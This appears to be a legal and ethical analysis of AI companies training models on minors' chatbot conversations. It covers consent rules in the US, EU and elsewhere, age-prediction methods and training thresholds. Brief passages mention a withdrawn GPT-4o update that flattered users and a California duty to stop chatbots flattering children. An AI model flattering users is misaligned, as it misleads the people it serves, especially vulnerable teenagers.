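Michelle Meyer, a scholar of law and bioethics, defends company experiments in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Few people object when a company releases a new product to everyone without knowing how it will affect them. But if the company gives some users the new version and others the old one to find out which is better, people call it an experiment and demand consent. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". Meyer and Chabris write in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us* that people focus on the risks and the imbalance of power when a company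 compares A with B, but ignore the same problems when it imposes A on everyone.

The argument also applies to children. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for experiments on student learning, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment. The students face the same risk of an inferior lesson as in a controlled experiment, and the teacher learns less. But the paper also notes that the public objected strongly when technology companies unilaterally enrolled users in experiments.

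Psychologists disagree about how widespread this reaction is. Experiment aversion is the tendency to rate an experiment less favourably than the treatments it compares. Mazar and colleagues ran one direct replication of the original studies and six variations, and concluded that the effect was neither robust nor generalizable. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly. Michelle Meyer's point about consistency would hold even if the bias were rare.

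There is a strong argument against putting heavier rules on live comparisons than on ordinary releases. If a company needed a board's approval to try a less flattering model on a tenth of its teenage users, but not to release a more flattering one to all of them, the rules would discourage it from finding out which was safer. Companies can still miss problems when they test, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew, even though the people who tried it before release had liked it. A better test would have checked whether the update harmed users as well as whether they liked it.

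Meyer's argument supports training on minors' chats much less than it supports live comparisons of models. A live comparison changes what the teenager receives, whereas in training the company takes material from the teenager and uses it for other people. A company can compare two models without training either on those chats. It could also meet Meyer's objection by reviewing untested releases that might harm teenagers, instead of leaving both tested and untested changes unreviewed.

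### Whether review boards could cope

The practical objection is that review boards are slow and best suited to single studies. A board normally examines a plan with a stated question, a defined group of participants and an end date. An AI company trains repeatedly on chats that arrive continuously from millions of people, and may not know in advance what it will use them for. Reviewing every training run would be costly, and a board that saw hundreds of nearly identical requests might soon stop reading them closely.

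Similar worries have blocked wider reform before. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*, President Bill Clinton and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments were among those who argued on moral grounds that private research should be covered too. But the prevailing view was that extending the Common Rule to all research on people would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce, especially as most of the added studies would be low-risk.

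Stricter rules could also make companies more secretive. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes an argument that companies kept running experiments like Facebook's after the outcry but stopped talking about them. Companies already have some reason to keep quiet, because publishing with a university can bring in a review board, while training a product in private does not. Protections that applied whenever a company used a child's chat, whether or not it published anything, would remove this reason for secrecy.

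Comparable protection does not require the same procedure. Klitzman and Appelbaum suggest that social media companies voluntarily submit their plans to a respected independent board, because employees may not judge their own company's work objectively. Kuhs would use regulation to extend review board standards to online research, and would never accept a data policy as consent to research that aims to manipulate behaviour. The voluntary approach is quicker, but it depends on the cooperation of companies that may have the most to lose if a board rejects their plans.

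An independent board could approve a standing set of rules for routine training instead of approving each training run. The rules could specify which minors' chats a company may use, whose agreement it needs, what it must remove first and which kinds of model it may train. The company would return to the board only when it wanted to do something new, such as training on ratings it had collected only to track satisfaction. The board would decide in advance whether the company may train on teenagers' accounts of family conflict, and whether a thumbs-up may count as approval of anything beyond the reply, so it would not need to read the 15-year-old's chat.

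## Checking what the law allows

In the United States, a company needs a parent's consent before it trains a model on the chats of a child it knows to be under 13. No federal privacy law gives a 15-year-old similar protection online. New York has filled much of that gap by requiring the teenager's own consent. California will go further starting in July 2027, by allowing chatbot companies to use minors' data only for a short list of purposes that probably excludes routine training. In the European Union, whether a company needs consent depends largely on which legal ground it chooses.

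A company used to laws that let it train once the right person consents can easily misjudge California's approach. Where the law instead limits the purposes for which data can be used, a parent's or teenager's agreement may make no difference.

### Children under 13 in the United States

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers online services aimed at children under 13, and other services that actually know they are collecting personal information from such a child. These services must notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the detailed requirements from 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amendments.

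A chat can be personal information even if it names nobody. The rule's definition includes information about a child or the child's parents that a service collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as an account name. A 12-year-old's description of an argument at home counts if the service stores it with the child's account.

As quoted by the law-firm blog Data Protection Report (2025), the FTC said in its commentary on the amendments that disclosing a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service and requires consent. Parents must be able to agree to a service collecting and using their child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. Disclosure for AI training therefore requires separate parental consent.

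Suppose a homework app for 10-year-olds runs on another company's model. If the app's owner passes the children's chats to that company, which trains its own models on them, the owner needs the separate consent. If the owner instead builds its own model and trains it on the chats, it discloses nothing to a third party, so the FTC's sentence does not apply, even though the children's words could influence the model just as much.

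A company that trains its own model still needs a parent's consent, because the general rule covers use of a child's data as well as disclosure. The notice to parents must also explain how the company intends to use the data, so a company that never mentions training can hardly claim that parents agreed to it. But the company can apparently ask for one consent for both the chatbot and the training. A parent who wants the child to have the chatbot would then have to accept the training too.

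Section 312.7 of the rule also bars a company from making an activity conditional on a child disclosing more personal information than the activity reasonably requires. The FTC treats this ban as applying even when a parent consents. A chatbot company therefore couldn't require a 10-year-old to answer questions about their family just to gather training data. But a child who describes a quarrel to get advice about it has disclosed only what the advice requires. Training on that description later collects nothing more from the child, so the section does not clearly prevent it.

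Some commenters on the draft wanted the FTC to close this gap. Mental Health America, a nonprofit, asked it to expressly prohibit companies from using a child's information unless the use was reasonably necessary and served the specific purpose for which they collected it. Common Sense Media wanted guidance that companies should de-identify and aggregate most, if not all, children's data used for machine learning. The FTC left section 312.7 unchanged.

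The amended limits on storage may restrict in-house training more. Under the FTC's amendments, a company must delete a child's information once it is no longer reasonably needed for the purpose it was collected for, and may never keep it indefinitely. The company must also publish a policy that states its business need for keeping the data and a timetable for deleting it. If it told parents that it collected chats only to answer the child, it can't store them for next year's training. If it listed training as a purpose, how long it can keep them depends largely on the wording. "Training our next model" has an end, but "improving our services" could continue for as long as the company exists. Even then, the ban on indefinite storage would still apply.

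Data Protection Report points out that the FTC did not explain whether the consent requirement for AI training covers data collected before the amendments took effect, how the deletion rules apply to training data, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training.

The rule does not protect the 15-year-old who told a chatbot about a quarrel. It may also fail to protect a 12-year-old who claims to be 14 on a general-purpose chatbot, unless the company learns the child's real age.

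### Teenagers in New York

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since 20 June 2025, protects users under 18. For children under 13, it allows whatever COPPA allows. A company may process the data of a user aged 13 to 17 only if the processing is strictly necessary for one of several listed purposes or the teenager has given informed consent. The Act applies when the company actually knows that the user is a minor, or when its service is aimed primarily at minors.

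The listed purposes include providing or maintaining a product the teenager asked for, fixing technical errors, and running the company's internal operations. The Act excludes research and development from internal operations, and training a new model is clearly product development, though companies often describe model training as an internal matter. A company could try to call the training maintenance instead, but it would then have to show that using teenagers' data was strictly necessary.

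A company that wants to train on a New York teenager's chats should ask the teenager. It must make the request separately from other requests, explain that the use isn't strictly necessary, and let the teenager refuse and keep using the service. Refusal must be the most prominent option. A training setting that is on by default does not meet these conditions.

OpenAI's setting for linked accounts looks hard to reconcile with the Act because it is on by default and only the parent can change it. Google's setting for teenagers is off by default, which is closer to what New York requires. But the same setting also controls access to other features, so it is unclear whether a teenager who turns it on to find a school file has received a separate request about training. The Act makes the 15-year-old's own agreement decisive even if a parent disagrees, but a thumbs-up doesn't count as informed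 consent.

### California before Adam's Law

The California Consumer Privacy Act has a special rule for minors' data, but the rule doesn't cover in-house training. A business may not sell or share the data of consumers it knows to be under 16 unless the consumer agrees, or a parent agrees for a child under 13. *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a 2024 bill, notes that this restriction doesn't extend to collecting and using the data. A more general provision limits every use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose the data was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. A company that mentions training in its privacy policy can argue that it meets this test.

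The 2024 bill, AB 2877, did not become law. It would have required developers to get consent before training on the data of anyone under 16. Parents would have decided for children under 13, and teenagers aged 13 to 15 would have decided for themselves. Even with consent, developers would have had to de-identify and aggregate the data before training. In its analysis, the committee justified acting before training on the grounds that nobody could remove particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

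Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, tried again in 2025 with AB 1064, a broader bill on AI products for children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes a version that barred developers from knowingly or recklessly training certain risky products on a child's personal information without consent. The bill again let 13- to 15-year-olds decide for themselves. It defined consent only for children under 16, so it is unclear how a developer could have trained on a 16-year-old's data.

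A coalition that included the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected to the training restriction, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). The coalition argued that developers train on public web pages in bulk and can't review each item. Those pages almost certainly contain information about children, so a developer might seem reckless merely for collecting them. This objection is serious for web pages but weak for chats, because a chatbot company stores chats by account and can leave out an account once it knows that the user is a minor.

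Senators removed the training restriction, along with other parts of the bill, on 5 September 2025, so Governor Gavin Newsom's veto in October was not a judgement on training with minors' data. He vetoed what remained because its limits on chatbots' behaviour might have led companies to ban minors altogether.

### What Adam's Law allows

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", a term that includes any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, apart from some exempt products such as customer service bots. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

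The limits on data are in section 21813, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company may not sell the personal information of a user under 18 that it gathers through the chatbot. It may use or share this information only as far as necessary for one of three purposes, unless another part of the law authorises the use:

- to provide or maintain a product or service that the child requested
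- to protect user safety, security or the integrity of the service
- to comply with the law or defend legal claims

Training isn't on the list, and the law does not expressly forbid it either. Earlier drafts also regulated the use of data without naming training. The March 2026 version would have prohibited any sale, sharing or use of a child's personal information that the law did not expressly authorise. *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce for several trade groups, objected that the draft authorised no uses and covered all of a child's personal information, wherever the company had obtained it. A company that merely offered a companion chatbot might have been unable to use a child's data for anything.

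The final text addresses both objections by listing permitted purposes and covering only data gathered through the chatbot. But the new list created the main uncertainty about training, which is how much a company can do to "maintain" a service.

A company could argue that maintaining a chatbot includes retraining it. Slang changes, facts go out of date and people find new ways around safeguards, so a model that never learns from recent conversations may serve teenagers worse over time. The company could also point to the bill's history. AB 2877 and AB 1064 had restricted training by name, so lawmakers knew how to do it. While they were considering SB 1119, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked them to prohibit training on children's conversations, but the final law contains no explicit prohibition.

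However, the lack of a specific ban on training is weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted, because section 21813 lists what companies may do and forbids the rest. Lawmakers did not need to name training to exclude it, just as they did not need to name market research. The draft already forbade all unlisted uses when the Center for AI and Digital Policy made its request.

The wording of the list also counts against the company, because the data must be necessary to provide or maintain a service "requested by the child user". The 15-year-old asked for help with a quarrel, and the service can give that help without training its next model on the conversation. Microsoft promised not to train Copilot on signed-in minors' chats and evidently still maintains Copilot, which makes necessity harder to show.

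Adam's Law also requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a "substantial modification", which includes a new version that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. Training that produces such a version is difficult to describe as mere maintenance. The California Consumer Privacy Act, from which Adam's Law takes its definition of personal information, also distinguishes between maintaining a service and improving it. Its list of business purposes includes maintaining a service's quality or safety, improving or upgrading the service, and internal research for technological development. Adam's Law uses "maintain" but leaves out improvement and research.

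The stricter reading is therefore more persuasive for routine training of new models. "Maintain" could still cover a small repair, such as using a few recent chats to fix a model that has begun to misread a common phrase. No court has ruled on the question because the section is not yet in force.

Safety work has a firmer legal basis. A company could probably use some minors' chats to train a filter that detects talk of self-harm, because protecting users is one of the listed purposes. Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from giving children excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. So the company might use the 15-year-old's chat to test whether a new model still flatters people who describe a family quarrel, if it really needed that chat. Training a model to imitate the reply that earned the thumbs-up would be much harder to justify as safety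 or legal compliance.

Section 21813 has no exception for consent, so neither parents nor teenagers can authorise more uses of data. Parents can change several other settings under Adam's Law, including time limits and whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. But if training is not a permitted use, a California parent cannot make it lawful by leaving OpenAI's training setting on. This spares families from having to judge a technical request, but it also prevents a well-informed 17-year-old from choosing to contribute.

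A company might try to avoid the limits by de-identifying chats, because the California Consumer Privacy Act doesn't count de-identified data as personal information. But removing the account name is unlikely to de-identify a chat that tells a detailed story about a family.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and parents can sue over actual harm caused by violations of some of the law's safety requirements, but not over violations of section 21813. A court will therefore interpret "maintain" only if a public prosecutor brings a case about training.

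The public may learn sooner how companies interpret it. From July 2027, any company that lets minors use a companion chatbot must publish a general description of how it complies with the data limits. Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million also need an independent audit of their compliance by 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later. Smaller companies are exempt from the audit until 2032.

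Companies may also challenge the law in court. Courts have blocked parts of an earlier California law on children's online services, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, partly because its terms were too vague. But in 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a broader challenge that argued the Code restricted speech, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The committee thought the companion bill's clear prohibitions, such as its advertising limits, were less open to a vagueness challenge than duties that depended on possible harm to a child. A limit that depends on what is "necessary" to "maintain" a service is less clear than an advertising ban.

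### A proposed federal ban

The *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), U.S. Senate bill S. 4199, would prohibit companies that offer chatbots from processing a user's personal data to train an algorithm if they know the user is under 18. They also could not transfer the data to anyone else for training. Both prohibitions would apply even with consent.

The definitions cover most of the steps from conversation to trained model. "Personal data" includes what a user types or uploads, as well as inferences that a company could reasonably link to the user. A thumbs-up stored with an account would probably count too. "Algorithm" covers anything derived from machine learning, so the ban would apply to a reward model as well as to the chatbot.

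The bill makes exceptions for finding risks of harm to users and for addressing risks that a company has identified. A company could use the 15-year-old's chat to discover that its model flatters teenagers. It might also be able to train on the chat to correct the problem, since that would address an identified risk. Unlike California's list, the exception doesn't require the use to be necessary, so a company could weaken the ban considerably by describing enough of its training as risk reduction.

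A stricter limit would take effect once the FTC had written rules on how long a chatbot may use what a minor tells it. A company could then process a minor's input only to respond during the current session, within the FTC's time limit, or for the same work on risks. Storing old conversations for other uses would become very difficult.

The bill would apply if a company actually knew a user's age or if the circumstances fairly implied it, but it would not require the company to check ages or collect more information about them. This avoids making every user prove their age, but the ban would miss minors the company had no reason to suspect were underage. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and parents could sue. States could still pass more protective laws.

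Industry's objection to the 2025 California bill is weaker here, because the definition of personal data excludes publicly available information. A more relevant criticism is that minors could get a worse service than adults, which is a risk with any blanket ban. The exceptions would help only where the worse service put minors at risk of harm. They might not cover a chatbot that merely gives a 15-year-old dull or unsuitable advice.

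Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current congressional term ends in early January 2027.

### Consent and legitimate interests in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. For training on chats, the realistic choices are usually consent and "legitimate interests". The second lets a company use people's data without asking them, unless their interests outweigh its own.

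Article 8 sets the age at which a child can consent to an online service at 16, but countries may lower it to as low as 13. In Germany, a parent would have to give or authorise consent for the 15-year-old, while in France and Sweden the teenager could decide alone. Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent. If it relies on legitimate interests instead, it doesn't need consent from the parent or the teenager, although users have a right to object.

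In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could support developing an AI model, but a company can't choose this ground merely because it is more convenient. The company must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against people's rights. The weighing depends partly on what users reasonably expect and on safeguards such as an effective way to opt out. The board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

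A company relying on legitimate interests should find the balancing test harder to pass when the user is a child, because the GDPR provision that creates this legal ground specifically mentions children's interests. A teenager who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with a parent probably doesn't expect the company to reuse the story for training. The parent has rights over their own data too, and may not know that the conversation took place. If the teenager mentions someone's health or sexuality, the GDPR also requires the company to meet an exception for sensitive data, such as explicit consent.

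When Meta began training on European adults' public posts in 2025, it relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and excluded the accounts of people under 18. This shows that a large developer can use that basis for adults while leaving minors out, but one company's caution doesn't establish what the law requires.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies could rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing AI. The proposal still required companies to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they used, and it kept the special mention of children. It would therefore have made this basis easier to invoke without guaranteeing that a company could use it for a 15-year-old's chats.

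### Rules in other countries

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's broad structure after leaving the EU, but set the age of consent to online services at 13. Under its Children's Code, which applies to services that people under 18 are likely to use, companies should collect only the data they need for the parts of a service a child is knowingly using, give children separate choices about the other parts, and use high privacy settings by default. A company that turned on optional training for a 15-year-old and tied it to use of the chatbot would struggle to defend that design.

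China's Personal Information Protection Law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to process it. The draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would require providers to get a user's separate consent before training on interaction data. Providers would also need a guardian's separate consent before giving third parties data collected in a special mode for minors. Under the draft, a 15-year-old's own consent could apparently be enough for the provider's own training, while a child under 14 would need a guardian's.

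India's approach is closer to COPPA, but it covers everyone under 18. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires verifiable consent from a parent before a company processes a child's data, and prohibits tracking children or monitoring their behaviour, with some exemptions. These duties take effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025. A company would then need a parent's consent to process a 15-year-old's chat in India, even if the chat was about that parent.

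Brazil's data protection law requires companies to process minors' data in their best interests. Under that law, the national regulator ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, partly because of the risk to children and teenagers. It lifted the order the next month after Meta agreed to changes, including leaving out the data of users under 18 while the regulator completed its inquiry. There is at least as much reason for caution with private conversations, such as one about a family quarrel.

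Australia's Privacy Act doesn't set an age at which a person can consent. Under the privacy regulator's guidance, a company that can't assess each young person's understanding may generally presume that someone aged 15 or over can consent, so the teenager in the quarrel could probably decide alone. A company that collected the chat for another purpose generally needs consent to train on it, unless training is related to that purpose and the user would reasonably expect it. Parliament has also required the regulator to produce a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026.

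## Finding out which users are minors

Consent rules for minors protect only the users a company recognises as minors. If a 15-year-old gives a false birth year at sign-up, the company could train on their conversations under its terms for adults, and it would not know to consult a parent or ask the teenager for separate consent.

COPPA and New York's Act apply to general-purpose services only when the company actually knows a user is underage, so a company that never looks for minors may have fewer duties than one that looks carefully.

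### Stated birthdates and signals from devices

The simplest method is to ask for a birthdate. This collects little information, but a child can defeat it by typing a different year. In a survey Ofcom published in 2022, about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with social media profiles had a profile age of 18 or over. Such surveys rely on people admitting what they entered, and children may have more reason to lie to a social network than to a chatbot.

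A false birth date can also do damage long after sign-up. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to get an account, the account will show an age of 18 when the child is 15.

A phone or app store can instead pass on an age that someone entered when setting up the device. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as summarised with the text of Adam's Law on GovBuddy, requires app developers to request a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and launches the app. A parent can enter a child's age once, and each app then receives a bracket instead of a birthdate. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered, and it can be wrong when a family shares a tablet. A teenager who opens the chatbot in a web browser may not trigger the request.

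### Face estimates and identity documents

Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a photo. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. One test applied a rule that some shops use for alcohol sales: accept anyone who looks 25 or older, and ask everyone else for more proof. In the immigration office photos, the best of 33 algorithms estimated that 0.2% of boys and 0.9% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over. The worst made this mistake with more than a third of them.

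These low rates depend on the seven-year margin. On the same photos, even the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24, so a cutoff at exactly 18 would let many 17-year-olds through. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth and image quality, and the researchers did not test disguises or make-up.

Newer software makes fewer mistakes. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest error rate under the 25-year rule in the same institute's tests was 1.7% in May 2026. Biometric Update gave the lowest rate in the first round, two years earlier, as 4.7%. These summary figures are higher than the ones for immigration photos and must come from a different way of combining the results, so they are better evidence of progress than of how well the software would judge a teenager's selfie.

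An Australian trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 suppliers also showed the need for a margin around age limits. Its report, as quoted by Biometric Update, describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, beyond which mistakes become very rare. The Australian Government presented the trial as showing that age checks are practical. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose chair resigned from the trial's advisory board, argues that the evidence contradicts some of the organisers' claims.

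An identity document gives an exact birthdate if it is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. Comparing its photo with a live selfie makes a borrowed document harder to use. But many teenagers have no suitable document, and those who do must reveal their name and face to whoever checks it in order to prove their age.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals may include the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. The system can treat someone as a minor even if they gave an adult's birthdate, and its prediction can change over time. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it will "default to a safer experience", according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

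That safer experience mainly limits content, such as graphic violence and sexual role play, and does not necessarily keep an account out of training when the user's age is in doubt. OpenAI leaves training on by default even for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and in its guidance on age prediction it just refers users to the training setting. Even if the system correctly moved the 15-year-old out of the adult version, OpenAI might still train on the conversation about the quarrel.

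If OpenAI moves an adult into the teen version by mistake, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can ignore the prompt and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections, or verify through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a birthdate or an age estimate, and the account may take up to an hour to update. This process isn't available to every account, and some places require verification by law.

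OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. This keeps adults from being repeatedly misclassified as minors, but if a 17-year-old passed the selfie check as an adult, age prediction could no longer catch the error.

OpenAI gives no error rates in either description of the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The report is from March 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The report doesn't give the share of adults the system classed as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some misclassified adults complained, many of them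 mainly about having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake.

A test from October 2026 suggests that the system can miss very strong evidence of a false age. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers told the chatbot that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test does not establish an error rate, because the accounts may not have resembled a real teenager's and OpenAI's system relies partly on patterns that take time to appear. But if a user has stated their age in a chat, OpenAI can hardly argue that it had no way to find out.

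The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Main errors | Cost | Extra data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birthdate | Children enter a false year | Almost none | A birthdate |
| Device or app store signal | False entry at set-up, shared devices, browser use | Low for each app, once the system exists | An age bracket |
| Prediction from behaviour | Minors who behave like adults, and the reverse; about 12% of minors missed in one report | Building and running a classifier | No new documents, but analysis of use and topics |
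| Face estimation | Large near the age limit; varies by software, sex and image quality | A camera, usually an outside supplier, and a second check for people who look young | A face image |
| Identity document | Borrowed or forged documents; people without one | Highest for most users, who must find and upload a document | Name, birthdate, photo and sometimes more |

### California's choice between checking ages and protecting everyone

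Adam's Law makes it harder for a company to benefit from not knowing which users are children. Under Section 21811, in the text on GovBuddy, a company with a companion chatbot must either determine each user's age or apply the law's protections for children, including the limits on data, to all users. It can determine age from the device signal or, if it can't, from the age determination that California requires under its law on addictive social media feeds.

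The duty also covers companies that bar minors. If Claude counts as a companion chatbot, Anthropic can't rely only on terms that set a minimum age of 18. It will also have to publish a general description of how it complies.

Giving every user the protections meant for minors avoids the need for age checks, but most large companies would lose a lot by doing so. By default, the chatbot could not draw on earlier conversations, and nobody could chat for more than two hours a day. The company could lift such restrictions only for users it actually knew to be adults. The data limits would also cover adults, so on the stricter reading of the law, the company could not routinely train on anyone's chats. This option might suit a small study tool whose owner has no plans to train on its users' chats.

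Section 21811 has no delayed start date, unlike the data limits, so it presumably takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even then, a company that chooses to determine users' ages can get them wrong. If someone entered an adult's birthdate on the 15-year-old's phone, the company could apparently follow the prescribed method and still treat the teenager as an adult.

### A stricter threshold for training

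An age classifier typically gives each account a score for how likely it is to belong to a minor, and the company chooses the score at which it acts. As an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, and 80,000 of them (8%) belong to minors. Its classifier correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

The classifier flags 72,000 minors and misses 8,000. It also flags 46,000 of the 920,000 adults. If the company trained only on the 882,000 unflagged accounts, 0.9% of them would still belong to minors, and the company would use those 8,000 minors' chats on adult terms.

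The company could exclude accounts from training at a lower score. The table shows what might happen if this raised the share of minors caught to 98% or 99.5% but also flagged many more adults.

| Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors left in the pool | Adults left out | Accounts in the pool | Minors' share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | None | 80,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 8% |
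| 90% | 5% | 8,000 | 46,000 | 882,000 | 0.9% |
| 98% | 20% | 1,600 | 184,000 | 737,600 | 0.2% |
| 99.5% | 50% | 400 | 460,000 | 460,400 | 0.09% |

Flagging 20% of adults would be hard to defend if it decided which features people could use. In this example, 184,000 adults would face restrictions or have to show their face or a document to remove them. If the company used the stricter threshold only for training, those adults would notice no difference. The training pool would have about a sixth fewer accounts than under the looser threshold, and 80% fewer minors. Using separate thresholds for training and for product features therefore makes sense. This approach has a limit, shown in the last row, where removing another 1,200 minors would also remove 276,000 more adult accounts.

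A classifier that looks for schoolwork and youthful language would probably mistake many 18- and 19-year-olds and some teachers for minors and exclude them, so the next model might learn less from these adults. The minors it missed would probably include many older teenagers who write like adults. If minors sent more messages on average than adults, they would make up a larger share of the chats than of the accounts.

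### Leaving out doubtful accounts

Privacy advocates object that age checks collect sensitive data from everyone to protect a minority of users. Adults lose some anonymity, and stolen face images and identity documents could harm both minors and adults. Suppliers may also keep more data than they need. In preliminary findings quoted by Biometric Update, the organisers of the Australian trial reported that some suppliers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age.

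Predicting age from behaviour doesn't require users to provide documents, but it can be intrusive in other ways. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* lists school year, transaction history, email metadata and patterns of device use among the information that such predictions can use. A chatbot company also has its users' conversations. The 15-year-old's account of the quarrel might clearly reveal their age, but the company would have to analyse it for that purpose.

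This is a serious objection to demanding proof of age from everyone who wants to use a chatbot. It is a much weaker objection to leaving doubtful accounts out of training, because the company can do that without asking for a selfie or a document to settle the user's age. It can exclude any account that is too new to judge or whose stated age conflicts with the device signal. A company that already predicts ages for safety reasons can reuse those predictions. One that doesn't could rely on the stated age and the device signal, though it would miss more minors.

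Excluding these accounts would also reduce a legal risk. At the looser threshold in the example, 61% of the flagged accounts belong to minors. It is unclear whether such a flag gives a company "actual knowledge" of a given user's age, but the question matters much less if the company doesn't train on any of the flagged accounts.

The exclusion has to cover earlier chats as well as new ones. The 15-year-old might describe the quarrel weeks before a new prediction moves the account into the teen version, and by then the company may have copied the conversation into a training dataset. If the company waited before using any chats for training, it would have more time to find out which ones came from minors.

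## Asking the parent and asking the child

Once a company knows that a user is 15, it has to decide whom to ask before it trains on their chats. US research rules normally require both a parent and the child to agree, so either can keep the child out of a study. COPPA requires only the parent's agreement, and only for children under 13. None of the chatbot settings described so far collects agreement from both the parent and the child.

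### How a review board decides whom to ask

A review board first assesses the level of risk, which affects whether one or both parents have to agree. Sections 46.404 to 46.407 of the Department of Health and Human Services' regulation set out four categories of research with children.

Section 46.404 covers studies with no more than minimal risk. The board must find that the researchers have made adequate arrangements to ask for permission and assent, and it may accept one parent's permission. Section 46.405 covers riskier studies that could directly benefit the children in them, such as a trial of a new treatment. The likely benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as that of the available alternatives. The board may accept one parent's permission for these studies too.

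Section 46.406 covers riskier studies that offer the child no direct benefit. The risk must be no more than slightly above minimal, the experience must resemble what the children already go through in their medical, school or social lives, and the study must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about their disorder or condition. A study that fits none of these sections can go ahead only under section 46.407, which requires that it address a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare and that the Secretary of Health and Human Services approve it after consulting experts and the public. Under both 46.406 and 46.407, both parents must agree unless one is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or has no legal responsibility for the child.

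Model training fits comfortably only in the lowest risk category. Section 46.405 doesn't apply because training offers the child no direct benefit, and the category for research on a child's disorder or condition doesn't fit because quarrelling with a parent is neither. If a board decided that training on the 15-year-old's chat carried more than minimal risk, the board itself probably couldn't approve it. If it judged the risk minimal, it would normally want one parent's permission and the teenager's assent.

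The board must require assent from children it considers capable of giving it, taking account of their age, maturity and psychological state. According to HHS's advisory committee on research protections, there is no fixed age at which children can assent, and assent doesn't have to be in writing. For adolescents who understand about as well as adults, HHS advises researchers to provide information similar to what an adult would get. When the board has required assent, a child's refusal overrides the parents' permission.

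A board can set assent aside on three grounds:

- The children's capability is so limited that researchers can't reasonably consult them.
- The study offers an important benefit to the children's health or well-being that they can get only by taking part.
- The study meets the conditions under which a board could waive an adult's consent.

A company can consult a 15-year-old, and training on their chats is not a treatment, so only the general waiver remains. It matters most for chats the company has already stored.

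HHS generally wants researchers to ask the parent before the child, but it accepts the reverse order for some minimal-risk studies. In its example, researchers studying responses to music ask children at school and send a permission request home with those who want to take part. The order matters more for a chatbot, because asking the parent reveals that the teenager uses it. A company that asks the teenager first doesn't need to contact the parent if the teenager says no.

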